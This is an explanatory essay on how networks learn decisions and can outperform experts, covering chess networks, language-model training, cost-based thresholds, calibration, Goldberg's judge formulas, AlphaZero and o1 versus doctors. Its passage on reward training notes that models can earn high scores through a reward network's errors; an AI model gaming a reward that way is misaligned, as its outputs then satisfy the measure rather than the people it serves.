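| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 2711 | 99.8% |

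The largest network was 412 points behind its teacher, which corresponds to about 9 points out of 100 games.

The largest network earned a more famous rating, 2895, in 174 fast games against people on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, but against bots on the same site the network's rating was only 2299. To explain the gap, they suggest that people resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win, that ratings among people and among bots may not be comparable, and that bots punish tactical mistakes more severely.

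Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ones and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses the word for a later network, but its evidence is puzzle scores and five wins against one player rated above 2100. Ratings also depend on the opponents. In *CHSM8* (2026), Ruoss's 270-million-parameter network was rated 2505 from games against Stockfish and the 136-million-parameter one 2584, which reverses their ranking.

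With labels from only 10,000 games, about 17 million moves, networks with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit, improving on the training moves while getting worse on new ones. Increasing the data to 100,000 games eliminated the overfitting.

Variety in the training positions also mattered. Ruoss and colleagues had removed duplicate positions from the training set. When they trained a small network on positions in their natural proportions, so that common openings recurred, its puzzle score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. Giving Stockfish ten times as long to work out each label made no clear difference, but the type of label made a large one. With equal numbers of examples, a network that learned only Stockfish's preferred move finished about 250 points below one that learned the chances of winning. Ruoss and colleagues think this may be largely because the network that learned only the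 preferred move saw only good moves in training.

The labels also made the network sometimes switch between winning plans and fail to finish the game. The training data recorded all of Stockfish's forced wins as a 100% chance of winning, whether they took three moves or five, so training did not reward choosing the quicker one. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked winning, so the network had some help from search in those positions. The network also receives only the current board position, so it cannot plan to avoid a draw by repetition.

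Later networks play better with less computation. Monroe and colleagues trained one with 191 million parameters on games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, had played against itself. It was rated 2466, compared with 2299 for Ruoss's largest network on the same scale, and used about a third as much computation per move. Some of the gain may come from the different training games. But in a small-scale trial that changed only how the network represents the geometry of the board, the new design added 83 points.

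That network still has trouble with puzzles that require looking far ahead. Miłosz and colleagues found that when it picks a move directly, without comparing the resulting positions, it solves 99.9% of puzzles with a checkmate in one move but only 58.0% of those with a checkmate in five. When they trained a copy on puzzles alone, its puzzle score rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by about 258 points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Training improves whatever the loss measures, and in this case the loss measured puzzle solving, which was a poor proxy for playing well.

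Search still greatly improves play. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) is rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 when allowed 100,000 searches per move.

All these results come from standard chess. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network to copy Stockfish's preferred moves and then also tested it on variants of the game. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it came third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the back-row pieces at the start, and last in Horde, where one side has 36 pawns and no king. Yet 99.4% of its moves in Chess960 and 96.0% in Horde were legal, so its ability to make legal moves carried over much better than its ability to choose good ones. Against opponents on Lichess, it did about as well in Chess960 as in standard chess.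 The researchers suspect that people also rely on memorised patterns, which are less useful when the pieces are shuffled.

### How language models learn to decide

Researchers can also train a language model on engine labels. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) reports using 54.3 billion labeled chess moves. But the language models behind chatbots mostly learn to make decisions differently, starting with ordinary text.

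In the first stage, the network reads the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, which here is the token that came next. If a medical text recommends penicillin, training makes "penicillin" slightly more likely after similar words, so the network learns what writers tend to say, including their mistakes.

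A network can learn a surprising amount about chess from text. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model trained on text and then given some training in following instructions. It reached a rating of 1755 against bots and solved 66.5% of the puzzles.

The second stage trains the model on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good answers. The loss stays the same, but the model now learns to predict the answers. Before this stage, it might continue a question with more questions, as a page of exam problems would.

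The third stage uses rewards. A program can check the model's answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or test code the model wrote. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25. One common method makes the two successful attempts more likely, because they scored 0.75 above average, and the six failures less likely, because they scored 0.25 below. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

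Miłosz and colleagues describe the same problem in chess. An update can credit only the moves the network tries, so a move whose probability has dropped to zero can never recover. The earlier stages therefore have to make good answers likely enough for the network to try them.

Many answers can't be checked automatically, so developers often train a second network to predict which answers people prefer, and use its prediction as the reward. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because a model that does so can produce answers that score well only through the second network's errors.

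Checking only the final answer also means that a correct answer earns the full reward even if the steps towards it were wrong. These methods work better on some tasks than others. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a study that uses chess, notes that language models struggle at the game.

Language models often generate text partly at random, so the same facts can lead to different decisions on different runs. An output such as "call the patient back" also doesn't include the probability that the patient is ill, which a careful decision requires.

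### From a probability to a decision

A probability alone does not determine what to do. Let *p* be the chance that a patient is ill, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the clinic calls the patient back, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because the call is a mistake only if the patient is healthy. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Calling is the cheaper choice when

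(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

This is a case of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, the general principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001).

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for calling someone back is a 1/21 chance of illness, or about 4.8%. Take 1,000 people who each have a 5% chance of being ill, and count a false alarm as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 20. Calling them all back produces 950 false alarms, or 950 units of harm. Calling none of them back misses 50 ill people, or 1,000 units. At a 4% chance, calling everyone back does 960 units of harm and calling no one back does 800, so the clinic should not call them back.

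Software often uses a threshold of 50% unless someone changes it. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that this default is most likely not the best choice. It is right only if the two errors are equally bad. If missing an illness is 20 times as bad as calling back a healthy patient, a 50% threshold would still send home a patient with a 40% chance of illness. The expected harm of sending her home would be 8 (0.4 × 20), compared with 0.6 (0.6 × 1) for calling her back.

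Correct decisions can also cause harm, since a biopsy hurts even when it finds a tumour. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the rule that allows for this. C_FP becomes the extra harm of acting on a healthy person rather than leaving her alone, and C_FN becomes the extra harm of leaving an ill person alone rather than acting.

### When the probability is wrong

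The rule works only if *p* is accurate near the threshold. If a network halves every risk, patients with a true risk of 8% get a score of 4%, and the clinic sends them home. For every 1,000 of these patients, it misses 80 who are ill, at a cost of 1,600, when calling everyone back would have cost 920. If the network instead doubles every risk, patients with a true risk of 3% get a score of 6%, and the clinic calls them back. For every 1,000 of these patients, the false alarms cost 970, when sending everyone home would have cost 600.

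*Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of models for infections in dialysis patients, describes how inaccurate risk estimates can harm patients. If a model estimates a 60% risk of treatment failure when the true risk is 30%, doctors may remove a catheter needlessly, and the patient may permanently lose the form of dialysis that uses it. If the model estimates 20% when the true risk is 50%, an essential intervention may come too late.

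Errors far from the threshold may do no harm. If the threshold is well below 60%, a patient with an 80% risk and a score of 60% gets the same decision as she would with an accurate score. Flores and colleagues point out that a network can support the best decisions at one threshold if its scores fall on the correct side of it, even if they are otherwise inaccurate. But a clinic that later changes its threshold also needs accuracy at the new one. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* finds that miscalibration matters most for risks close to the threshold.

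The mix of training cases is a common cause of inaccurate probabilities. Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of ill and healthy people so that the network has enough cases of illness to learn from. If only 1% of the people in actual use are ill, the odds behind every score are 99 times too high. A score of 83% then means a true risk of about 4.8%, and a clinic that applied its 4.8% threshold to the raw scores would call back people with a risk as low as about 0.05%. Dividing the odds by 99 corrects the scores, provided that the disease looks the same in the training cases as in the people in actual use.

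Developers can easily overlook such errors. *Calibration*, an article on medical prediction, cites reviews that found researchers check calibration far less often than they check ranking.

### Where the costs come from

Someone has to choose the number 20, because it isn't in the clinic's scans and test results. Those can show how often illness goes with a certain pattern, and other records can show what a second scan costs or how much a delay shortens lives. But a person must still decide how many healthy people it is worth worrying to find one ill person early, and a patient, a hospital and an insurer may give different answers. In scikit-learn's credit example, a person added the table of costs that comes with the data.

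*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, handles this by reporting results for seven cost ratios. Its model estimates whether a kidney should stay in the usual sequence of offers or leave it. As the ratio rises from 0.1 to 9, the threshold falls from 91% to 10%. A kidney with a probability of 50% would stay in sequence under four of the ratios and leave it under the other three, even though the medical facts are the same.

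Past decisions do not establish how bad each kind of error is either, because each yes or no depended on both what people believed and what they wanted, as with the doctors prescribing antibiotics. Still, every threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors. A clinic that calls patients back at a 10% predicted risk is acting as if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody there has said so.

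Elkan recommends estimating the probabilities first and then accounting for how bad each kind of error is, which makes that judgment easy to revise. If the clinic loses half its follow-up appointments, each false alarm may take a place that an ill person needs. Its doctors might then decide that a miss is only 10 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold would rise to 1/11, or about 9.1%, and the network would not need retraining.

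## How a network can become better than the experts it learned from

In the bail study, a model trained to imitate judges would have cut missed court dates by more than the judges did. This is surprising because a network that minimized its loss on experts' decisions would reproduce those decisions exactly, including the mistakes, and so seemingly could never do better than the experts.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this can happen. In their basic setting, *k* experts face the same questions, and each training example carries the answer of one expert picked at random. The network with the lowest possible loss then gives each answer *y* to a question *x* the average of the experts' probabilities:

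*f*(*y* | *x*) = [*f*₁(*y* | *x*) + … + *f*ₖ(*y* | *x*)] / *k*.

In a chess position with one good move, suppose Ann plays it 60% of the time, Ben 50% and Carl 40%. A network trained equally on their moves gives it a probability of 50%. A program that picks moves at random according to the network's probabilities will play the good move half the time, which is less often than Ann does. For any way of scoring moves and any set of test positions, the program's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't be higher than the best expert's score.

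The program can instead always play the most probable move. If the other 50% is spread over several bad moves, none of them above 20%, it will play the good move every time and do better than Ann. Programs usually control how randomly they choose with a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1 they sample from the network's probabilities unchanged, and near 0 they almost always take the top answer. Zhang and colleagues prove that if always taking the top answer beats the best expert, sampling at a low enough temperature does too.

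The most probable answer can also be a bad one. If Ann, Ben and Carl usually make the same mistake, that mistake gets the highest probability, and a program at low temperature will repeat it almost every time.

### When errors cancel

Taking the top answer works like a majority vote among the experts. Suppose five experts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

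| Experts who are right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.7⁵ | 16.8% |
| Four | 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 | 36.0% |
| Three | 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² | 30.9% |
| At least three | | 83.7% |

With 25 such experts, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

Shared errors shrink this gain. Suppose every expert gets the same one question in five wrong, and each is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each expert still scores 70% overall (0.8 × 87.5%). A majority of five is right on 98.4% of the remaining questions, which is 78.7% of all questions, and adding more experts cannot raise the score above 80%. If the experts all make exactly the same mistakes, the majority also scores 70%.

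On yes-or-no questions, majority voting lowers accuracy when each expert is usually wrong. If five independent experts are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time. But when a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across many answers.

A network can surpass its expert even when it learns from only one. Zhang and colleagues show that if an expert knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random, a network trained on her answers will recover the best answer at low temperature, because her random picks are spread over all the alternatives while the rest of her answers fall on the best one. In practice few cases repeat exactly, so the network has to pool answers from cases it has learned to treat as similar. If it groups them badly, the most common answer in a group may be wrong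 for some of its cases.

### Chess networks that outplay their training data

Zhang and colleagues tested this on human games played on Lichess in 2023. They trained separate networks on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each network had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The researchers gave it no board, rules or player ratings. In test games it had five attempts to produce a legal move and lost if all five failed.

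Each network's rating came from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. At a temperature near 0, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached roughly 1500. The weaker of the two was rated about 1450, which gives it an expected score of about 93% against a player rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither network surpassed the players in its data.

Much of the gain came from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, the researchers compared the moves it made near temperature 0 with moves sampled at temperature 1. Stockfish's estimate of the average chance of winning was 39.95% for the low-temperature moves and 37.80% for the sampled ones. The average difference was only about two percentage points, but in some positions it was more than five. This fits the way weaker players tend to lose, by playing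 reasonably for a while and then blundering. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunders.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training data had too little variety. On their account, a player rated 1000 is something like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't explain the gap between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. If no player in the data has a 2000 player's understanding of the game, a vote among them cannot supply it.

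To check, they measured how varied people's moves were in about 3,000 common positions from each set of games. The variety fell as the rating limit rose, as it should if their explanation is right. But the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where almost every position is unique. The networks were also all the same size, and a network this small may be unable to learn to play much above 1500 from written game records.

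The same researchers found that lower temperatures also improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but they did not compare the models with the people whose writing the models had learned from. They say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. In the chess experiment, most of the networks' advantage probably came from moves that weaker players already find some of the time.

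### Specialists who know different things

So far we have assumed that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. But people mostly write about what they know, which gives a network another way to surpass the experts it learned from.

Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 20% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 55%. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal text in the training data and the doctor wrote the other 10%, with these shares reversed for the medical text, a network that samples from what it learned will be right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83% of the time in both fields. It beats both experts on the whole test, even at a temperature of 1. If each had written half of the text in both fields, the network would score 55%, the same as each expert.

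Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, express the requirement for two experts, *a* and *b*, as a condition on the average over test questions:

average of (*r*ₐ − *r*_b) × (*g*ₐ − *g*_b) > 0,

where *r* is how well an expert does on a question and *g* is the share of the training text on that question that the expert wrote. In the example the product is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for both kinds of question. If people wrote most about the subjects they understood least, it would be negative.

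Abreu and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to surpass its sources: cancelling errors, picking the right specialist and combining what different specialists know. To study each separately, they built an artificial world of linked facts. They copied the pattern of links from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with invented ones so that no language model could have been trained on the facts before. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, produced paragraphs of simple sentences. The researchers trained language models on these paragraphs and had them complete facts.

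To test whether experts' errors cancel out, researchers gave each of 100 experts a random 20% of the facts and false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on paragraphs by these experts completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose its most likely answer, but only close to 20% when it sampled at a temperature of 1. The most likely answer is usually right because about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the true answer to a typical question. If the other 80 are spread over 40 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only about two votes. However, the researchers made the experts' errors independent, and they note that real people often share misconceptions.

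To study specialists, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and had each expert master a few, so that each knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts, the models still came close to perfect accuracy, and they did better the more closely the experts kept to their own subjects.

Combining knowledge from different experts was much harder. Suppose one expert knows that Mara works at a certain shipyard and another knows which town the shipyard is in. Neither knows which town Mara works in, but a model that learned from both has the two facts needed to answer. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge. It completed the single facts almost perfectly. On questions that needed facts from two experts, it was right only 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing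 from which names tend to appear together.

Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37%. Letting the model first write out the intermediate step, the name of the shipyard, raised it to over 60%, because the model then needed only two separate lookups. A network can therefore contain every fact needed to answer a question and still answer it wrong. Abreu and colleagues note that their three categories leave out discovery, in which a model acquires a skill that none of its sources had.

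### A formula fitted to one judge

Psychologists had found a simple version of error cancelling more than fifty years earlier. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists had seen each patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a separate weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

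Goldberg then compared the psychologists' ratings and the formulas' results with the diagnoses. In 25 of the 29 cases, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on, though the average improvement was small. A typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and a typical formula's results had a correlation of 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

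The improvement comes from consistency. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same scores differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. Goldberg used an equation that separates the parts of a judge's accuracy:

accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

*R*ₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, *G* is how closely the judge's formula agrees with that sum, and *R*ₛ is how closely the judge follows his own formula. *C* measures valid judgment that the formula leaves out, such as noticing an informative combination of scores. The formula's accuracy is *G* × *R*ₑ, which for a typical psychologist in the study was 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist's inconsistency (*R*ₛ = 0.77) reduced his accuracy to 0.24, and his judgment outside the formula (*C* = 0.08) added back about 0.05, for a total near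 the 0.28 that Goldberg observed. A formula is less accurate than the judge when his judgment outside it adds more accuracy than his inconsistency removes.

The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to that average did no better, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The best psychologist reached 0.39, well above the typical formula. A formula fitted to the diagnoses reached 0.46 on the cases it was fitted to, so learning from the correct answers worked much better than imitating a judge.

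*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* reports that formulas with random weights can predict about as well as formulas fitted to a judge's decisions. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan kept the direction in which each factor should count and picked the weights at random. On Goldberg's patients, the random formulas averaged 0.30, almost the same as the formulas fitted to the psychologists, and equal weights gave 0.34. In a study where students predicted other students' grades, the judges averaged 0.33, their formulas 0.50, random weights 0.51 and equal weights 0.60. In these studies, the experts' useful contribution was knowing which factors mattered and in which direction, and the rest of the formulas' accuracy came from adding the factors up consistently.

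Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that formulas fitted to experts' judgments predict better than the experts. In that study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right about 74% of the firms on average, and formulas fitted to their judgments were right about 72%. But the outcome of such a comparison can depend on how the inputs are prepared. Some of the financial ratios had very uneven distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the formulas, 72% of the formulas predicted better than the loan officers they were fitted to.

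Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. The average correlation with the right answer was 0.55 for people's judgments and 0.64 for formulas fitted to those judgments. The formulas had a larger advantage when the judges were inconsistent or had little expertise, and a smaller one when the judges had to work out the relevant facts for themselves. These figures may overstate the accuracy of the formulas because, as Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge, only new cases can properly test them.

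Goldberg also quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a formula fitted to their decisions will contain that misconception too.

### Learning from self-play and search

A program can also improve without learning from human decisions. AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, first learned from the games of expert Go players and later defeated a world champion. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody had written successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn it from game records or self-play.

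*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero's training. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, along with a value *v* between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game. Before each move, the program searches by repeatedly playing out lines from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried much. The share of lines that begin with each move becomes that move's new probability. These new probabilities, π, are usually better than the network's own because they take the consequences of each move into account.

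The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the result *z*: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then moves the network's probabilities *p* towards the search's probabilities and its predicted value towards the actual result. Apart from a small penalty on large parameters, the loss is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*,

with the sum running over the possible moves.

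Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. In the search, A turns out to lose a piece a few moves later, and the trials end up divided 20%, 70% and 10%. The second part of the loss is then 1.18, and it would fall to 0.80 if the network matched the search. If the player to move went on to win and the network had predicted a value of 0.2, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Training reduces both parts, so in similar positions the network will give B a higher probability before any search begins. The next search then starts from better guesses and can use its trials on better lines, which gives the network better probabilities to learn from.

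AlphaZero's network still learns by imitation, but it imitates a stronger version of itself that has time to look ahead. This teacher improves whenever the network does, whereas the chess network that learned from Stockfish's labels had a fixed teacher and finished 412 points behind. AlphaZero also trains on the results of finished games. Without them, the network and the search could converge on wrong evaluations.

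AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions in total. It overtook Stockfish after four hours, although "four hours" needs some context, since 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games at the time. These were the results of its 100-game matches at one minute per move:

| Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (chess) | 28 | 72 | 0 |
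| Elmo (shogi) | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Zero after three days of training (Go) | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish, but not by looking at more positions: it examined about 80,000 a second, and Stockfish about 70 million. The two programs ran on different kinds of hardware, so the match was an imperfect comparison of methods. Because Stockfish was already far stronger than any person, the result is still strong evidence that a program can reach the top level without learning from human games.

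DeepMind (2017) wrote that AlphaGo Zero was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". This is a fair description of its training data, but people still supplied the rules, the search method and the network design. Much of what such programs learn also overlaps with what people know. For example, AlphaZero found the 12 most popular human chess openings by itself. This overlap does not establish how much its network contains that people don't know.

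The method depends on exact rules because the search tries moves and takes them back, and the program must compute exactly which position follows each move. A doctor choosing a drug has no such rules. Two patients with the same records may react differently, and nobody can undo a prescription to see how another would have worked. Researchers could build a simulated patient, but a search for the best treatment would tend to find treatments that look effective because of the simulation's mistakes.

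The program also needs a result it can score automatically, millions of times, without dispute. Medicine often lacks such a result. If one treatment lengthens life and another reduces pain, someone has to decide how to weigh the two benefits, and that can't be settled by self-play. Mathematics problems with checkable answers are easier to score this way than most work outside games. Even in games, self-play gives a program little practice against styles it never adopts, and people have found ways to defeat very strong Go programs.

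### Signals that people do not read

A network can also surpass experts by using information that the experts do not see. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists had no known way to do. The network's AUC was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

No form of imitation could have taught the network to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye. Eye doctors would have guessed wrong about half the time, and even a vote among thousands of them would not have helped, because their guesses would have contained no information about sex. The network could learn the difference because its labels came from patients' records, so nobody needed to see it in the photographs. The network that found unexplained knee pain in X-rays had the same advantage, since its labels came from patients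 instead of radiologists.

Doctors already know their patients' sex, so the finding has little direct use. But the network's answers are easy to check against patient records, so the finding is unusually clear evidence that an image can contain information that specialists miss. The score alone doesn't show which part of the image carries that information, so specialists can't learn from it what to look for.

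### What each route requires

Each route works only under certain conditions, and many tasks meet the conditions for one route but not for others.

| How the network gets ahead | What it requires | Tasks that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling different experts' errors | Mistakes that differ between experts, with the right answer the most common one | Chess moves by weaker players; grading scans where the errors are random slips |
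| Removing one judge's inconsistency | A judge who uses the right factors in the right direction, and little valid insight beyond the recorded facts | Predicting students' grades; diagnosis from questionnaire scores |
| Picking the right specialist | Experts who write mostly about what they know | Factual questions across many fields |
| Combining specialists' knowledge | Every necessary fact in the training data, and practice at combining facts | Questions that link facts from two fields, though not yet reliably in the experiments |
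| Self-play with search | Exact rules and a result that a program can score | Chess, shogi and Go |
| Reading signals that people miss | A signal in the input, and labels that do not depend on people seeing it | Sex from retinal photographs; pain from knee X-rays |

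## Comparing the network with human experts on recorded cases

The easiest way to find out whether a network has surpassed experts is to test both on recorded cases whose answers are already known. Researchers give the network and the experts the same facts and score their answers. This puts nobody at risk, and a team can get through hundreds of cases in weeks. But researchers have to make many choices in setting up the comparison, and several of these can change the result by more than the difference they are trying to measure.

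### Setting up a fair contest

In the screening example, the network caught 87 ill people and the specialist caught 80. The same network would look far more impressive against a family doctor who catches 60. The right comparison is usually with whoever would otherwise make the decision, whether that is one person or a team. It should also include enough experts that one unusually good or bad one doesn't determine the result.

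The experts should have the same facts as the network, and the time and reference works they would have on an ordinary day. Giving both sides the same facts can conflict with keeping the experts' normal working conditions. A doctor normally sees her patient, while a language model gets a typed summary. Giving the doctor only the summary makes the comparison equal, but it prevents her from using part of her skill, so the result shows only whether she or the model is better at reading summaries.

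The cases must not be in the training data. Language models train on so much text that a published case may be in it, along with the answer. Cases that were never published are safest, followed by cases published after the model's training data ends.

If the answers are free text, the graders should not know whose answer they are reading. The answers should also be in the same format, because a grader who recognises a machine's style may grade its answers too high or too low. The researchers should decide what counts as correct before they see any scores.

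The mix of cases can change whether the network or the expert scores higher. Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 95% of patients with common illnesses and 20% of those with rare ones, while a network correctly diagnoses 90% and 80%. On a test of only rare illnesses, the network scores 80% and the doctor 20%. In a practice where 2% of patients have a rare illness, the doctor correctly diagnoses 93.5% of all patients and the network 89.8%.

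Finally, the researchers should report an interval around the difference between the two scores, since a different set of cases would have given a different gap.

### Six experiments with one family of models

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with doctors in six experiments. Five used written cases and o1-preview, an early version released in September 2024. Newer models had replaced both versions by the time *Science* published the results in April 2026.

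The first experiment used 143 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published as diagnostic puzzles. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. Doctors had attempted 101 of these cases in an earlier study, and the model did better than they had.

Because the journal's cases are published, the model might have seen some of them during training. Brodeur and colleagues therefore compared its accuracy on cases from before and after its training data ended. The model was right on 79.8% of the earlier cases (87 of 109) and 73.5% of the later ones (25 of 34), a difference that was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.59, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 59% of the time). But the check was weak because, with so few later cases, the 6-point difference has a margin of error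 of about 17 points either way. The result is compatible with no memorisation, and also with memorisation having raised accuracy on the earlier cases by 20 points.

The researchers also asked the model which test to order next in 136 of the cases. Two doctors judged its choice correct in 87.5% of them, but no doctors attempted the same task, so the result can't be compared with human performance. The two graders agreed 87% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. If each had given the top mark to nine answers in ten at random, they would have agreed on 82% of the answers (0.9² + 0.1²). Their agreement score, which corrects for chance, was only 0.26.

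In the second experiment, the researchers presented 20 teaching cases in four stages each and graded how well each answer set out its reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished their training) and 16 of 72 for residents (doctors still in training). A scale like this rewards thorough writing, which a language model can produce easily. The researchers also measured what share of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss appeared in the first list. The model's median was 92%, which was not significantly higher than that of the attending physicians, the residents or the older model GPT-4.

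The third experiment used five cases about what to do next for a patient. The model's median score was 89%, while doctors with ordinary reference works scored 34% and doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 41%. The doctors' scores came from an earlier study, and two new graders marked the model's answers using that study's scoring guide. More generous marking by the new graders could explain some of the gap, but hardly all of it.

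An early version of the paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, estimated the model's lead over doctors using ordinary reference works at 49.0 points, with a 95% interval of 31.7 to 66.3. The model had answered each of the five cases once. For the journal version, it answered each of them three times, and the interval narrowed to between 38.3 and 58.5. Repeated runs show how consistent the model is on those five cases, but not how well it would do on others.

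The fourth experiment is the best protected against memorisation, because its six cases have never been public. The doctors' scores came from a randomised trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The model's median score was 97%, against 74% for doctors with ordinary reference works. Brodeur and colleagues estimated the model's lead at 20.2 points after allowing for differences between cases and between doctors, but the interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9, so the lead was not statistically significant. Those doctors had completed 119 cases between them, while the model had given only six answers, so adding more doctors would have made only the estimate of the doctors' performance more precise.

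In the fifth experiment, the model estimated the chance of a disease before and after a test result in five cases from primary care. The researchers compared its estimates with those of 553 practitioners and with reference values that an expert panel had drawn from the medical literature. The practitioners' estimates varied much more than the model's. The model outperformed them most clearly in estimating the chance of heart disease after a test.

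### Real patients in an emergency department

The sixth experiment is the most realistic. The researchers drew 80 patients at random from two weeks of emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and the journal version reports on 76 of them. All had been admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care, so the sample excluded patients who were sent home, who may have had milder or vaguer complaints.

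The full o1 model and two attending physicians read the notes from each patient's record and listed up to five possible diagnoses. They did this at three points in the visit. The share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, was:

| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
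| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At admission, the gap between o1 and the first doctor was only two patients. By then the notes included the treating doctors' own assessments, which may be why the scores rose and moved closer together. The task was to give a second opinion from written information that other people had gathered. The two doctors specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine. Emergency doctors often care less about naming the exact disease than about how urgent the case is and where the patient should go. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept for that reason.

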